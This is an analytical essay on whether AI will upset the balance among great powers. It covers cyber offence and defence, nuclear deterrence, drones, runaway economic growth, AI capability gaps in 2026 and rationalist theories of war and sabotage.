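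Defenders are finding flaws faster too. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to figures from the NCSC's chief executive in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). At the start of November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of discoveries. On 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* recounts that the NCSC was responding to two AI models having solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours.

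Mathematical proof can help defenders more than a faster search for flaws. Developers can write a proof that a program is free of a given type of flaw, which a computer then checks step by step. In the zero-day model, this reduces the number of flaws of that type to zero, so even an attacker a thousand times more capable would find none. The obstacle has been the labour required. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. AI systems that write the proofs themselves could make the method practical for much more software.

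A proof covers only the properties it states. A proof that a program can't crash with a memory error offers no protection against a stolen password, a bribed employee or a flaw in the chip. The attackers the NCSC describes mostly get in through weaknesses that already have known remedies. Similarly, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that heavy investment helps the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model only if the defender makes it. The largest technology firms will invest, but organisations with old systems and few security staff often won't.

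Even a defender who invests may not be able to stop attacks by spending more. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a defender pays to find flaws and to repair them, and attackers give up once the rate of finding multiplied by the rate of repair reaches a threshold. Doubling both rates therefore quadruples the deterrent. But if attacks are continuing and the defender is already paying for both, cheaper repair doesn't move the product any closer to the threshold. The defender repairs flaws faster but spends less on finding them, so the product stays the same, although each flaw is open for less time.

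*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) compares what an extra unit of AI spending achieves for attackers and defenders. Offensive AI both strengthens attacks and weakens the defender's own AI, and the second effect grows with the amount the defender has invested. If so, a heavily automated defence becomes a target, whereas Garfinkel and Dafoe expect high investment to make defenders safer. The conclusions differ because Garfinkel and Dafoe's defender can run out of flaws to fix, while a defender relying on AI to recognise attacks never reaches a point where its work is complete. Software defence is closer to the first case when it uses proofs to rule out flaws, and closer to the second when it monitors for intruders.

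A lasting balance among several powers depends more on the security of each state's core systems than on that of its average firm. AI-assisted hacking may hurt hospitals and small companies for years without bringing down any major power. It would threaten a power's independence if attackers could disable its military command, take over its AI systems or cut off its electricity for months. Governments have the most reason to isolate these systems, rebuild them and prove them correct, and they have to do so before an enemy gets in.

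### Nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons currently protect their owners almost regardless of who has the advantage in conventional war. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition: if the winner would lose more from war than it would gain from victory, nobody attacks, even when success is certain. In the invented example above, the condition holds if the winner would lose more than 0.5 per period, or half its own resources. Nine countries have nuclear weapons and many others are protected by an ally's. These weapons meet the condition only if enough of them would survive a first strike and reach their targets, so AI could undermine it by helping an attacker find them or shoot them down.

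Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the earlier pace. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to serve for decades. Before the last of them first deployed, detection would be fifty years ahead of what its planners expected at the end of its life. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not estimate how likely it is.

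There are good reasons to doubt that AI will make submarines easy to find. Seawater absorbs light and radio waves within short distances, and faster research can't change that. Sound travels much further, but it bends with temperature and salinity and has to be picked out from the noise of waves, ships and animals. Better algorithms can extract more from a faint signal, but not from one completely lost in the noise. If searchers detect a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour and then lose contact, five hours later it could be anywhere in a circle of nearly 8,000 square kilometres. The side operating the submarine can also use AI to design quieter hulls, plan routes and deploy decoys.

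An attacker must also find practically all of the submarines at the same time. If it has a 90% chance of locating and destroying each one, independently, it has only a 35% chance of destroying all ten submarines in a fleet at sea. Against a country with a single submarine on patrol, which is Britain's normal practice, its chance is 90%. Better sensing would therefore make small nuclear forces vulnerable long before large ones, and might reduce the number of independent powers without leaving only one. However, a new type of sensor could reveal the whole fleet at once, and the chances of destroying each submarine would then no longer be independent, as this calculation assumes.

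Mobile launchers on land can be seen from above, but they are hard to tell apart from other trucks. Satellites and drones already gather more images than people can examine, so AI should help a great deal in finding launchers. But a launcher can move after the attacker finds it. During a missile's 30-minute flight, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 20 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys launchers within 4 kilometres, covering that area takes about 25 warheads. Tracking the launcher throughout and steering the weapon in flight would cut the number to one or two. The defender can respond with tunnels, dummies, jamming and attacks on the satellites. In 1991, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, controlling the air over mostly open desert, but could not confirm that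 they had destroyed any.

Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. By the formula used for the warship, if 200 warheads each faced two interceptors with an 80% chance of hitting, an average of eight would get through. If AI raised that chance to 95%, the expected number would fall to 0.5, still leaving roughly a 40% chance of losing at least one city. Decoys make this harder, because above the atmosphere a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and a defender that can't tell them apart must shoot at everything. The attacked country could also deliver its weapons by cruise missile or torpedo, or smuggle them in.

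A power that combined a first strike with a defence would have better prospects. If the strike destroyed 90% of an arsenal of 400 warheads, and the defence stopped 90% of the remaining 40, four would get through. That would be the worst disaster in the attacker's history, but whether the prospect would deter it depends on how much it values the future. Bressler and colleagues treat the damage from war as continuing through all later periods, as if it were never repaired. If the damage is instead a single loss, a state that values the next period at 60% of this one is deterred by losing 1.25 periods' resources, while a state that values it at 99% is deterred only by losing about 70 periods' worth. A very patient ruler or AI system might therefore accept the loss of four cities if it was sure that it would itself survive.

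AI could weaken nuclear deterrence without ever making a disarming strike reliable. Still, a would-be conqueror can't rehearse such a strike, and would be staking everything on several untested systems working together the first time. That uncertainty probably protects large arsenals better than hiding submarines in the ocean does.

### Drones and mass production

Cheap drones could make numbers matter more than quality in war. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a scenario in which millions of expendable drones attack an aircraft carrier and its escorts and overwhelm defences that cost far more than the swarm. They expect larger swarms to favour attackers at first. Defenders may eventually do better with drones than with missiles, since defensive drones can hover around a target, coordinate with one another and take on several attackers in turn.

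The outcome depends on how many drones can usefully converge on one place. Mass production helps the defender only if the attacker ends up with more drones than it can use at one site. Suppose each side has 10,000 drones and the defender must protect 100 sites. It can station 100 at each, while the attacker can send all 10,000 against one and outnumber the defence there a hundred to one. If both sides build a hundred times as many, the attacker can send a million against 10,000, which is the same ratio. But if each side can operate only 20,000 drones around one site before they crowd each other out, the attacker's advantage there drops to two to one. If both fleets then doubled, the two sides would be equal at that site.

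A long front is easier to defend than scattered cities and power stations, because defenders can cover the ground in front of them almost continuously. In Ukraine, both armies used enormous numbers of small drones in 2024 and 2025 while the front moved slowly, although mines, artillery and shortages of soldiers also slowed it. Factories far behind the front are harder to protect from deep strikes, and a power whose strength comes from mass production has many of them to guard.

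Replacing soldiers with machines would also remove some of the defender's traditional advantages. Bressler and colleagues mention that people fight harder for their own country, for ground they already hold, and when they expect the invader to massacre them. A robot fights equally well on either side of a border. On the other hand, several of history's fastest conquests succeeded because surrounded defenders panicked or surrendered, and AI systems would do neither.

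Biological weapons fit none of these patterns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attack already has the advantage in biological warfare and that AI may increase it. A pathogen is a poor tool of conquest if it spreads back to whoever released it. It could still end a balance by destroying the powers in it. Actors other than those powers might also gain the ability to make one.

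### Temporary advantages and technological maturity

When attack has gained a sudden advantage, defence has often caught up. Siege cannon made medieval walls obsolete in the fifteenth century, and Italian engineers responded with a new type of fortress. The German army took around three million prisoners in the Soviet Union in the second half of 1941, but by 1943 Soviet forces had learned to defend in layers and stopped a major offensive at Kursk. Bressler and colleagues note that the Soviets had the space to fail repeatedly while they learned. The French army collapsed in 1940 before it could adapt.

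AI would probably make these swings between attack and defence faster, but without speeding up every response equally. Software can be updated within hours, while a fleet of submarines takes decades to replace. An attacker might therefore gain an advantage for some years, even if defence would win in the end. Those years could be enough to make conquest permanent, if the victor prevents the defeated from ever recovering, whereas a temporary advantage to defence only postpones conquest.

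This danger would pass if new kinds of weapon stopped appearing. At *technological maturity*, when little of importance remains to be invented, every power could in time have the same weapons, and none would have to fear a surprise weapon from a rival. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) makes a similar argument about AI capabilities near a performance ceiling. A leader normally protects itself by having better systems than its attackers, but it loses this protection at the ceiling. Its safety then depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence. One of the paper's examples of technology that favours attack is an excellent protein model that still can't easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker model.

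Nobody knows where the balance would settle. Software may end up favouring defenders, because a correct proof that a program is secure stays correct. Explosives and pathogens seem likely to go on favouring attackers, because cities and bodies are fragile and many different things can destroy them. Conquest, however, requires the attacker to be left with something worth having. If, once the technology matures, it is easy to destroy a rival but hard to survive its retaliation, the world would be stable in the way the Cold War was, with peace resting on fear. The risk of war each year would then come from accidents and misjudgement, which would remain possible however mature the technology became.

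If retaliation could be prevented, a power's safety would depend on its size relative to its rivals. If technology were equal and an attacker needed three times the defender's strength to win, a power would be fairly safe from a rival twice as strong, but not from one five times as strong.

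## Whether a small lead in AI grows into dominance

Even where defence has the advantage, a rival that grows faster could become too strong to resist. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson argues that the country leading in AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage this way, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson treats these conclusions as tentative and leaves war out of the analysis, including the possibility that other countries attack the leader before it gets too far ahead.

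### How growth can widen a lead

Countries have recently doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow exponentially at the same percentage rate, their shares of combined output stay constant, so a country with 60% keeps 60%. Shares diverge under *superexponential growth*, in which the percentage rate rises as an economy gets bigger.

Davidson expects AI to produce faster-than-exponential growth once it can do both mental and physical work. Today a country can invest its income in more machines but can't buy more workers. With AI and robots, it could turn output into workers, who would produce more output. That alone would make growth fast but still exponential, since twice as many workers and machines produce about twice as much. But the larger workforce would also do more research, which would raise the growth rate by making every worker more productive. Davidson acknowledges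 that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

The essay illustrates the argument with the formula

Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t),

where Y<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy that has doubled in size grows twice as fast. Output runs to infinity at time 1/(kY<sub>0</sub>), which comes sooner for a larger economy. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and *k* is such that the larger grows at 3% a year to begin with and the smaller at 2%. The leader's output would become infinite after about 33 years.

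| Leader's progress towards infinity | Years elapsed | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 120 | 60 | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | 30 | 600 | 100 | 6 to 1 |
| 99% | 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 51 to 1 |

The follower is on the same curve as the leader but stays 16.7 years behind, so it reaches the leader's starting output of 60 after 16.7 years. The ratio of the leader's output to the follower's grows because, as the leader speeds up, each year of delay leaves the follower proportionally further behind. If the delay is *L* and the leader's output becomes infinite in *R* years, the ratio is 1 + *L*/*R*. After 30 years, *R* is 3.3 and the ratio is 6.

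No real economy could follow this curve to the end. At the 99% mark the leader would be doubling its output every 12 weeks, and soon afterwards every day. The growth rate must level off at some point, because factories take time to build other factories, and energy and raw materials run short. If both economies settle at a doubling time *D*, the ratio of their outputs settles at 2<sup>L/D</sup>. With a delay *L* of 16.7 years, that is about 3 to 1 if the fastest possible doubling takes ten years, and over 300 to 1 if it takes two. Davidson says that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly everything, and thinks that it could double in weeks at the limit of technology.

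Even if a small lead grows, it might not be permanent. The leader stops growing when it reaches technological maturity, and the others then catch up unless the leader has already taken resources they can't replace, such as those in space.

### Trade and self-sufficiency

The formula treats each country as a separate economy, but real economies are connected. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one but does not grow eight times as fast. Both draw on the same technology and trade with the same partners. If countries trade freely, the formula applies to the trading bloc rather than to each country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

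Davidson concludes that a leader needs more than half of world output to win this way. By the same formula, it could win with a smaller share if its rivals were divided. A country with 40% would outgrow two separate blocs with 30% each, but not one bloc with 60%.

A country or coalition could come to produce most of the world's output in several ways. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The American share is already about a quarter, so it can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from one-third to eight-thirds, the American share would be 73%. The comparison is generous, because Britain started from a very small share and never came near half. China might reach a majority instead if building superintelligence required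 enormous industrial expansion. A coalition would have the easiest path, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

A second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, factories run by the Taiwanese company TSMC, and suppliers in many other countries. Davidson replies that cutting off trade might reduce everyone's output to a third but leave the leader with the same share of the total. If growth were fast enough, output would soon recover. The leader could also separate its economy gradually, or use the threat of separation to get trade terms that preserved its lead.

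This reply assumes that both sides suffer about equally. In the example above, if the leader's output fell to a third and the follower's only to a half, each would be left with 20 and the lead would be gone. The side that depends more on foreign suppliers therefore has to replace them before it can risk a break in trade. A supplier like ASML could also get a share of the gains by refusing to sell cheaply and waiting for a competing buyer.

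### Whether laggards can copy fast enough

Davidson finds the third objection the most convincing. A laggard can buy, imitate or steal what the leader had to discover from scratch. This spread of technology, or *diffusion*, allowed Japan and then China to grow much faster than the United States for decades. Governments have long struggled to prevent it. Britain banned the emigration of skilled textile workers and the export of textile machinery, but in 1789 Samuel Slater memorized the designs and sailed to America. He soon had a mill running in Rhode Island, and a century later the American economy was larger than the British one.

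AI advances have leaked in similar ways. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a graph showing that scores improved with thinking time. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to a company's model can also collect its answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation.

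The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee has reason to stress this because it wants to penalise such extraction. If it is right, China's ability to stay near the frontier depends partly on access that American companies could restrict. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation may leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

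Davidson expects a lot of diffusion even if American companies have the best AI, because most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are in other countries. A superintelligent American system could show workers in an existing German factory how to build advanced robots. The American company would profit, but the robots would be in Germany, and the next generation would probably be built there too. If several American companies competed for the work, German firms might keep most of the gains. A monopolist could charge more and instruct its AI not to help foreigners copy anything.

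How well copying protects rivals from dominance depends on how far the leader advances while they copy. If copying takes five years and the leader's productivity doubles every 30 years, the leader stays only about 12% ahead. If its productivity doubles every year, the same delay leaves it 32 times as productive as its rivals. Copying can therefore preserve a balance only if it speeds up along with invention.

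One commenter on Davidson's essay argued that leaks, spying and reverse engineering would not let other countries keep up with the leader. These happen at human speed, so a country whose research ran a hundred times faster than normal would have moved on before anyone had taken its latest product apart. Leaks and spying would also dwindle once AI systems did the research, because no human researcher would need to know the important secrets and a foreign government could not place a human spy on a team of AIs. A few people would still have to maintain the buildings and chips, but far fewer than the thousands who now work on frontier models.

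The reply in the same discussion was that technology probably spreads much less through spying than through sales and publications. A laggard with good AI could also copy faster, and working from a finished product should be easier than inventing it. The disagreement then depends on how good the laggard's AI is. German engineers working unaided would be too slow, but they might keep up if they could use AI nearly as good as the leader's. They might also have time if software progress slowed while robots and factories still needed years to multiply.

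Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country or bloc could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to block diffusion. Its government would have to stop its companies from selling many of their best products abroad, accepting lower income now for a larger share of the world economy later. Competing companies would resist, and many citizens would object to making the whole world, including other democracies, poorer.

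Davidson sees two main ways such an effort might happen. The United States and its allies could extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, though a winning bloc might later split in the same way. Or a small group could seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, which would remove the internal resistance.

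The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, published in January 2026, raises the possibility that AI will separate countries as the Industrial Revolution did, and describes American dominance as the administration's aim. But it proposes to achieve global dominance partly by exporting technology, which is one of the main ways technology spreads. Exports could keep foreign customers dependent on American suppliers, but they also give those customers technology to study and use.

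Technology has never spread equally to everyone. Many poor countries remain far behind two centuries after Britain industrialised, because copying technology takes skilled workers, capital and reliable electricity. The spread of AI may help a few capable rivals stay independent without doing much for the rest of the world.

### Could a single company do it?

Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world. The company would first need to monopolize frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before its competitors do and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to turn this temporary lead into factories, robots and power stations. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, which is far too much to buy.

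Suppose, however, that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital that can build more of itself and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If its capital doubles every month, it will have $512 trillion by then, more than everyone else combined. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

| Doubling time of the company's capital | Capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
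|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 2 months | $23 trillion | 17 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 12 months | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

The calculation assumes that the rest of the world's capital doesn't grow. Davidson originally thought monthly doubling was unlikely, estimating that soon after AI matched human abilities, physical capital would take about a year to double. A later addition to the essay makes the scenario more plausible, arguing that AI would first rapidly improve its own software, so the company would start its industrial expansion with AI much better than human-level.

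A company could control diffusion more easily than a country could, because a single management can refuse every sale that helps a competitor. But its government would have strong security reasons to intervene before the company acquired more industry than a great power. Davidson considers the company scenario plausible but unlikely.

### How fast capability would have to double

A leader also has to improve its AI quickly enough to use its head start. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge writes that an AI system can gain a decisive advantage by improving itself only if the time it takes to double its capability is much shorter than its lead time over its closest competitor.

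If two AI systems follow the same growth path, with one *L* months ahead, and capability doubles every *D* months, the leader is 2<sup>L/D</sup> times as capable. A six-month lead makes it 1.4 times as capable if the doubling time is a year, twice as capable if it is six months, and 64 times as capable if it is one month.

Millidge doubts that doubling would be so fast. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a six-month lead would allow only one or two new generations. More chips and electricity also take months or years to obtain. The leader could improve the ordinary software around its model much faster, and a model that learned continuously wouldn't need a full retraining to get better. Nobody knows how much improvement these faster methods could bring.

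Whether a lead grows depends on the returns to self-improvement as well as its speed. Suppose capability *C* grows at a rate proportional to C<sup>β</sup>, and a rival follows the leader's path after a fixed delay. If β is 2, as in Davidson's growth formula, the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's keeps rising. If β is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant. If β is below 1, the ratio shrinks. For example, if β is 0.5 and both start from almost nothing, a leader with a six-month head start is four times as capable as its rival after the leader's first year, but only 1.2 times as capable after five years.

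Millidge thinks β is probably below 1. Developers must multiply the resources they use for training each time they want to reduce a language model's prediction errors by the same amount. Algorithms seem to have improved at a steady percentage rate, but only while the AI field was growing rapidly. Millidge's main counterexample is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

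But these measures may understate the returns. A small reduction in prediction errors can be enough for a model to complete a useful task that it used to fail. Also, none of the evidence comes from AI systems doing all the research. If they did, the number of researchers would grow as fast as chips and software allowed.

### The gaps in 2026

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, up from 6 points a year before that, which lets readers convert a gap in points into months.

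The two leading laboratories were almost level in mid-August 2026. Anthropic's best released model scored 162.5 and OpenAI's scored 161.7, a difference of about three weeks of progress and well within the margin of error. The best models from Google, xAI and Meta were five to six months behind, but a single release can change such a ranking, and Google had not released one of its larger models since February.

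China's best model on the index was Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July with a score of 157.3. An American model had first passed that score in March, a little over four months earlier. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese delay since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, so Kimi K3's delay was close to the shortest in that period.

Some observers think that understates China's progress. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that the model had overturned the usual estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by six to eight months (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China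 Daily, 2026) puts the performance gap at around 3%. Kimi K3 is also about 3% below the leader on Epoch's index, but that percentage is a poor measure of the gap because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The difference in scores equals more than four months of progress.

Government tests have found larger gaps. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for evaluating AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring. That model was not China's strongest on Epoch's index, which may explain part of the difference.

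A model that is a few months behind overall can be much weaker at a skill that matters in a conflict, such as hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on 41 tasks based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The leading American models managed to run any code they chose in an average of 20 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

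Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit how far any power with enough chips must fall behind. Epoch AI (2026) found that between January and May the best of them were on average four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed models. At the usual rate of progress, 14 points a year, 8 points is nearly seven months, so even one index can give different estimates of the gap. *How far behind are open models* reports a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't see in advance.

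AISI (2026) estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months for earlier releases. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

A hundredfold advantage takes between six and seven doublings, so for each time gap, the leader would gain that advantage if the doubling time were less than about a seventh of the gap.

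| Comparison | Gap | Doubling time that would give a hundredfold lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI behind Anthropic, August | About 3 weeks | About 3 days |
| Best Chinese model behind best American, July | 4 to 5 months | About 3 weeks |
| Open-weight behind closed, January to May | 4 months | About 18 days |
| Open-weight behind closed in hacking, October | 6 to 7 months | About a month |

AI has improved at hacking too slowly to meet Millidge's condition, which calls for many doublings within the gap between the leader and its rivals. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the length of task that the best models complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The open-weight model GLM-5 was also 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, so the leader could handle tasks about twice as long. Progress would have to be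 nearly seven times faster for the same gap to produce a hundredfold lead.

Comparisons of released models could miss part of a lead. A laboratory might have a much better model in private use, and if it stopped releasing models, its competitors could also no longer train on its models' answers. Even if the delay between competitors stays constant, the gap in ability widens when progress speeds up. A seven-month delay meant a gap of 3.5 points at the old rate of 6 points a year, and it means a gap of about 8 at 14 points a year. Davidson's growth example shows the same effect on a much larger scale.

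The close race between Anthropic and OpenAI makes it hard for either to establish the monopoly that Davidson's company scenario requires. It protects other countries less, because both companies are American. If the US government brought them together, its lead over China would still be four to eight months.

Turning that lead into economic dominance would also require factories, and China already produces nearly a third of the world's manufactured goods, about twice the American share. If AI allowed manufacturing capacity to double every year, an eight-month head start would multiply American capacity by about 1.6, which is not enough to overtake China before China began expanding at the same rate. If capacity doubled every month, the same head start would multiply it by 256.

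## Why shifting power can cause war, and what bargaining can prevent

A power that expects a rival to outgrow it may start a war while it still has a chance of winning. Davidson's account of how one country could outgrow the rest omits this response. How likely such a war is depends on what the two sides could agree on instead, since both would lose lives, factories and money by fighting.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why rational states would accept those losses. In his example, two people can agree on how to divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

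More generally, let p be side A's chance of winning, and let c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> be the harm war does to each side, as a fraction of the prize's value. A prefers any share above p − c<sub>A</sub> to fighting, and B prefers any settlement that leaves A with less than p + c<sub>B</sub>. The shares between these limits are the *bargaining range*. If the odds are equal and the harm to each side is 0.1, the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If war harms both sides, this range always exists, even when one side is much stronger.

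But the division follows the balance of strength, so bargaining can prevent a war without saving the weaker side. If a power has only a 5% chance of winning, and its losses from war would equal 10% of the value at stake, it would rather give up everything than fight. A series of rational concessions could therefore end a multipolar outcome without a war.

### Why rational powers might still fight

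Fearon finds three explanations for war that are consistent with rationality: private information, commitment problems and prizes that can't be divided.

Private information can make both sides too confident. Suppose war would leave each side worse off by 10% of the value of what they are disputing. If each believes it has a 65% chance of winning all of it, each will insist on at least 55%, and no division can satisfy both. Sharing information may not correct their overconfidence, because each side can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength.

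Suppose B doesn't know whether A would win with probability 0.7 or 0.3. B can guarantee peace by offering A 0.6, which leaves B with 0.4. If B offers 0.2 instead, only a weak A accepts. B then keeps 0.8 if A is weak, and gets 0.2 from the war if A is strong. The low offer gives B more on average if B thinks the chance that A is strong is below two-thirds. A can't prevent the war by announcing that it is strong, because a weak A would make the same announcement.

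AI could make such errors more common. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein) argues that AI capabilities are hard to measure and can jump suddenly as systems grow. Goldstein is writing about wars between AIs and humans, but two states that depended on AI would have the same difficulty judging each other. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that spies can count planes and missiles far more easily than they can assess AI capabilities. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already hacked its systems.

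Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, seem impossible to divide. Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing explanation for war, because states can usually compensate the loser with money or with concessions on something else. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a war over an indivisible prize is a lottery that destroys part of the prize, so both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds. They don't, because the loser could ignore the draw and fight anyway. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them could not be trusted to keep it later.

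Powell thinks that formal work on war has concentrated too heavily on private information. Fighting reveals each side's strength, so wars caused by private information should end fairly soon. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Britain's decision to fight Germany in 1939 doesn't fit this explanation well either, because the British became more willing to fight as they learned more about what Hitler wanted.

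These explanations can't predict individual wars. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a coin came up heads. The models can still show which changes would make war more likely.

### When a declining power attacks

The commitment problem that matters most for AI comes from a *power shift*, a change over time in what each side would gain from a war. Suppose two sides divide resources worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow. A war today would settle how both are divided but destroy a fraction *d* of them. The declining side would win with probability 0.7 today but only 0.2 tomorrow.

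Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2(1 − d), or 1.4(1 − d), to the declining side. If it waits, the most it can get today is all of today's resources, worth 1. Tomorrow the rising side need only offer it what a war would then be worth, which is 0.2(1 − d). The declining side therefore attacks if

(1 − d)(1.4 − 0.2) > 1,

which is true when war would destroy less than a sixth of everything. If its chance of winning falls only to 0.6, the left-hand side is at most 0.8 and it never attacks.

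Both sides lose from this war. If *d* is 0.05, fighting today is worth 1.33 to the declining side and 0.57 to the rising side. Both would prefer a deal that gives the declining side everything today and 0.35 tomorrow, for a total of 1.35, and gives the rising side the remaining 0.65. But tomorrow the rising side could get 0.76 by fighting, so it would break the deal, and the declining side knows this in advance.

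The threshold of a sixth assumes that tomorrow the rising side keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell's condition for a breakdown is stricter because it lets the rising side promise all of that saving to its rival. The table gives the thresholds under both assumptions.

| Declining side's chance of winning tomorrow (70% today) | Attacks if war destroys less than this, when the rising side keeps the saving | Attacks if war destroys less than this, when the declining side gets it |
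|---|---|---|
| 60% | Never attacks | Never attacks |
| 40% | Never attacks | Never attacks |
| 30% | 9% | 5% |
| 20% | 17% | 9% |
| 0% | 29% | 17% |

Both the size and the speed of the decline matter. Suppose the division repeats forever and both sides value the next period at 90% of the present one. If the declining side's chance of winning a war drops from 70% to 20% in a single period, no deal can prevent an attack unless war would destroy at least about 30% of everything. If the same drop takes ten periods, a deal is possible as long as war would destroy at least about 3%, because the rising side can spread its concessions over all ten. An AI lead that took decades to build would therefore be much less dangerous than one that appeared within a year.

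Rising powers should avoid war in these models, because their position improves if they wait. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) object that Germany and Japan were weak, rising states and still went to war in the Second World War. They argue that earlier models fail to explain how a state's growth depends on its international economic environment. Japan relied on American oil and attacked in December 1941, a few months after the United States cut off the supply. A country catching up in AI might feel similarly trapped if its rivals controlled its access to chips.

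Powell shows that the same mechanism explains wars over concessions that would themselves shift power. Giving up positions like the Golan Heights, or Czechoslovakia's border defences in 1938, makes the next demand harder to resist. Advanced chips are similar, because a power that hands them over to keep the peace helps its rival build better AI, which the rival could use to demand more.

An advantage to striking first can have the same effect. Suppose two sides are evenly matched and each loses 0.1 by fighting, but attacking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to 65%. Each side could then expect 0.55 from a surprise attack, and no division gives both of them that much. Both would gain from an agreement not to attack, but each would be safer breaking it than waiting for the other to break it.

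Powell also describes a reason for war that can arise without a shift in power. Suppose two equal powers must each spend 30% of their income on arms forever to deter the other. A war would give each an even chance of owning everything and never having to arm again. Both would gain on average from fighting if the war permanently destroyed less than 30% of the world's resources. An agreement to cut arms would make peace more attractive, but only if each side could check that the other complied.

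### Sabotage against a leading AI project

If one country were about to build superintelligence, its rivals could attack the project without starting a full war. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predict that great powers will make such attacks, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If the threat works, the power shift never happens, so neither side needs to trust the other's promises.

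An attacker also expects to lose less from sabotage than from war. Suppose sabotage loses the attacker 2% of what is at stake and has a 10% chance of starting a war that destroys half of it. The expected loss is about 7%, which is small for a state whose chance of winning a war would otherwise drop from 70% to 20%. But sabotage only delays the leader, so the attacker may have to repeat it, risking war each time.

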